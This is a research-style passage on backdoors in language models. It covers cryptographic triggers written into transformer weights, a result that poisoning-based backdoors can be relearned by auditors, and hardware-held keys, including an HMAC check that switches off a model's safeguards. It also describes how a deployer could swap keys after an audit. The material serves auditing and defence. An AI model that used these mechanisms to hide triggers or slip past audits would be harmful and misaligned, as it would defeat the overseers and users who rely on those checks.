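Draguns and colleagues (2024), in *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, write cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights. According to Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, they claim that even someone with all the weights can't elicit the hidden behaviour. In a simple version, the weights could contain the hash of a password, and the model would hash part of each prompt and compare the result with the stored value. Someone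 reading the weights could find the hash but couldn't work backwards to the password.

Anyone who knows where to look can copy other keys out of the weights. For example, Campbell (2026), in *Parameter-Resident Cryptographic Material as an Unscoped Surface for Post-Quantum Migration*, built a 30-layer network that computes AES exactly, with the 128-bit key stored in its biases. Two programs that scan model files for malicious code found nothing, because they don't examine the weights for keys.

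Kaneko's own result, from October 2026, concerns backdoors that an attacker installs by adding examples to the training data. His key-localisation proposition applies to self-contained models, which compute everything from their weights and input. If the key is in the input, which includes any hidden instructions, an auditor who sees the input can read the key. Otherwise, the key can have influenced the weights only through the labels on the attacker's examples, which identify the trigger inputs. The model must then have learned the secret rule from those labels, so an auditor with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule without having to find the key.

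Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using secret rules about lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. An easy rule checked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers and 10,000 other lists, the backdoored models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the auditor's models identified the triggers with 85% to 93% accuracy. A hard rule multiplied all 16 numbers by secret values, added the results, and checked whether the remainder after dividing by 1,024 was at least 512. On this rule, both the attacker and the auditor stayed at about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, so the attacker couldn't install a rule that was too hard for the auditor to learn.

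The proposition doesn't guarantee that an auditor can find a key by reading the weights. It excludes tampering with random numbers and keys that someone writes directly into the weights, as Draguns and colleagues do. The auditor also needs examples of triggers, which may be hard to get. Khan's lock is the closest match among those described earlier, because the model learns its role keys from example prompts. The proposition doesn't cover HPNN, LLA or Tiered Language Models, whose keys act directly on the weights or the computation.

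### When the key stays in a chip

Kaneko also excludes models that depend on something external, such as a remote service that checks signatures. A key in a TPM or HSM can create the same dependence. Suppose the serving software sends part of each prompt to the chip, which uses its key to compute an HMAC. If the result matches a code at the end of the prompt, the software switches off the model's safeguards. An auditor who reads the weights, the prompts and the software can see the call to the chip but can't work out which codes will match, so it is better to forbid the call than to search for triggers.

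A lock on an ordinary server needs the chip only when the model loads. The unlocked model then runs on its own, and an auditor with access to the server's memory can read the key, compare the unlocked weights with the originals, and require the software to block further calls to the chip. If a lock added after training passes this check, the key restores only the original model, so any backdoor must have been there before the lock.

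An accelerator with HPNN's flipping units or LLA's switches uses the key in every protected calculation and never reveals it. The auditor can read the locked file and query the model but can't see the calculations in between. A second key in the accelerator could turn the same file into a different model, as in Guo and colleagues' experiments, and the deployer could switch to that key after the audit. The auditor therefore needs evidence from the hardware that the accelerator will use only the declared key.

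With a post-hoc lock, the auditor can also help choose that key. The deployer first commits to the finished weights. The deployer and auditor then each commit to a random number, reveal it, and derive the key from both numbers. Because the key didn't exist when the deployer committed to the weights, nobody could have prepared the weights for it. This procedure doesn't work for a Tiered Language Model, because its developer needs the key before training begins.
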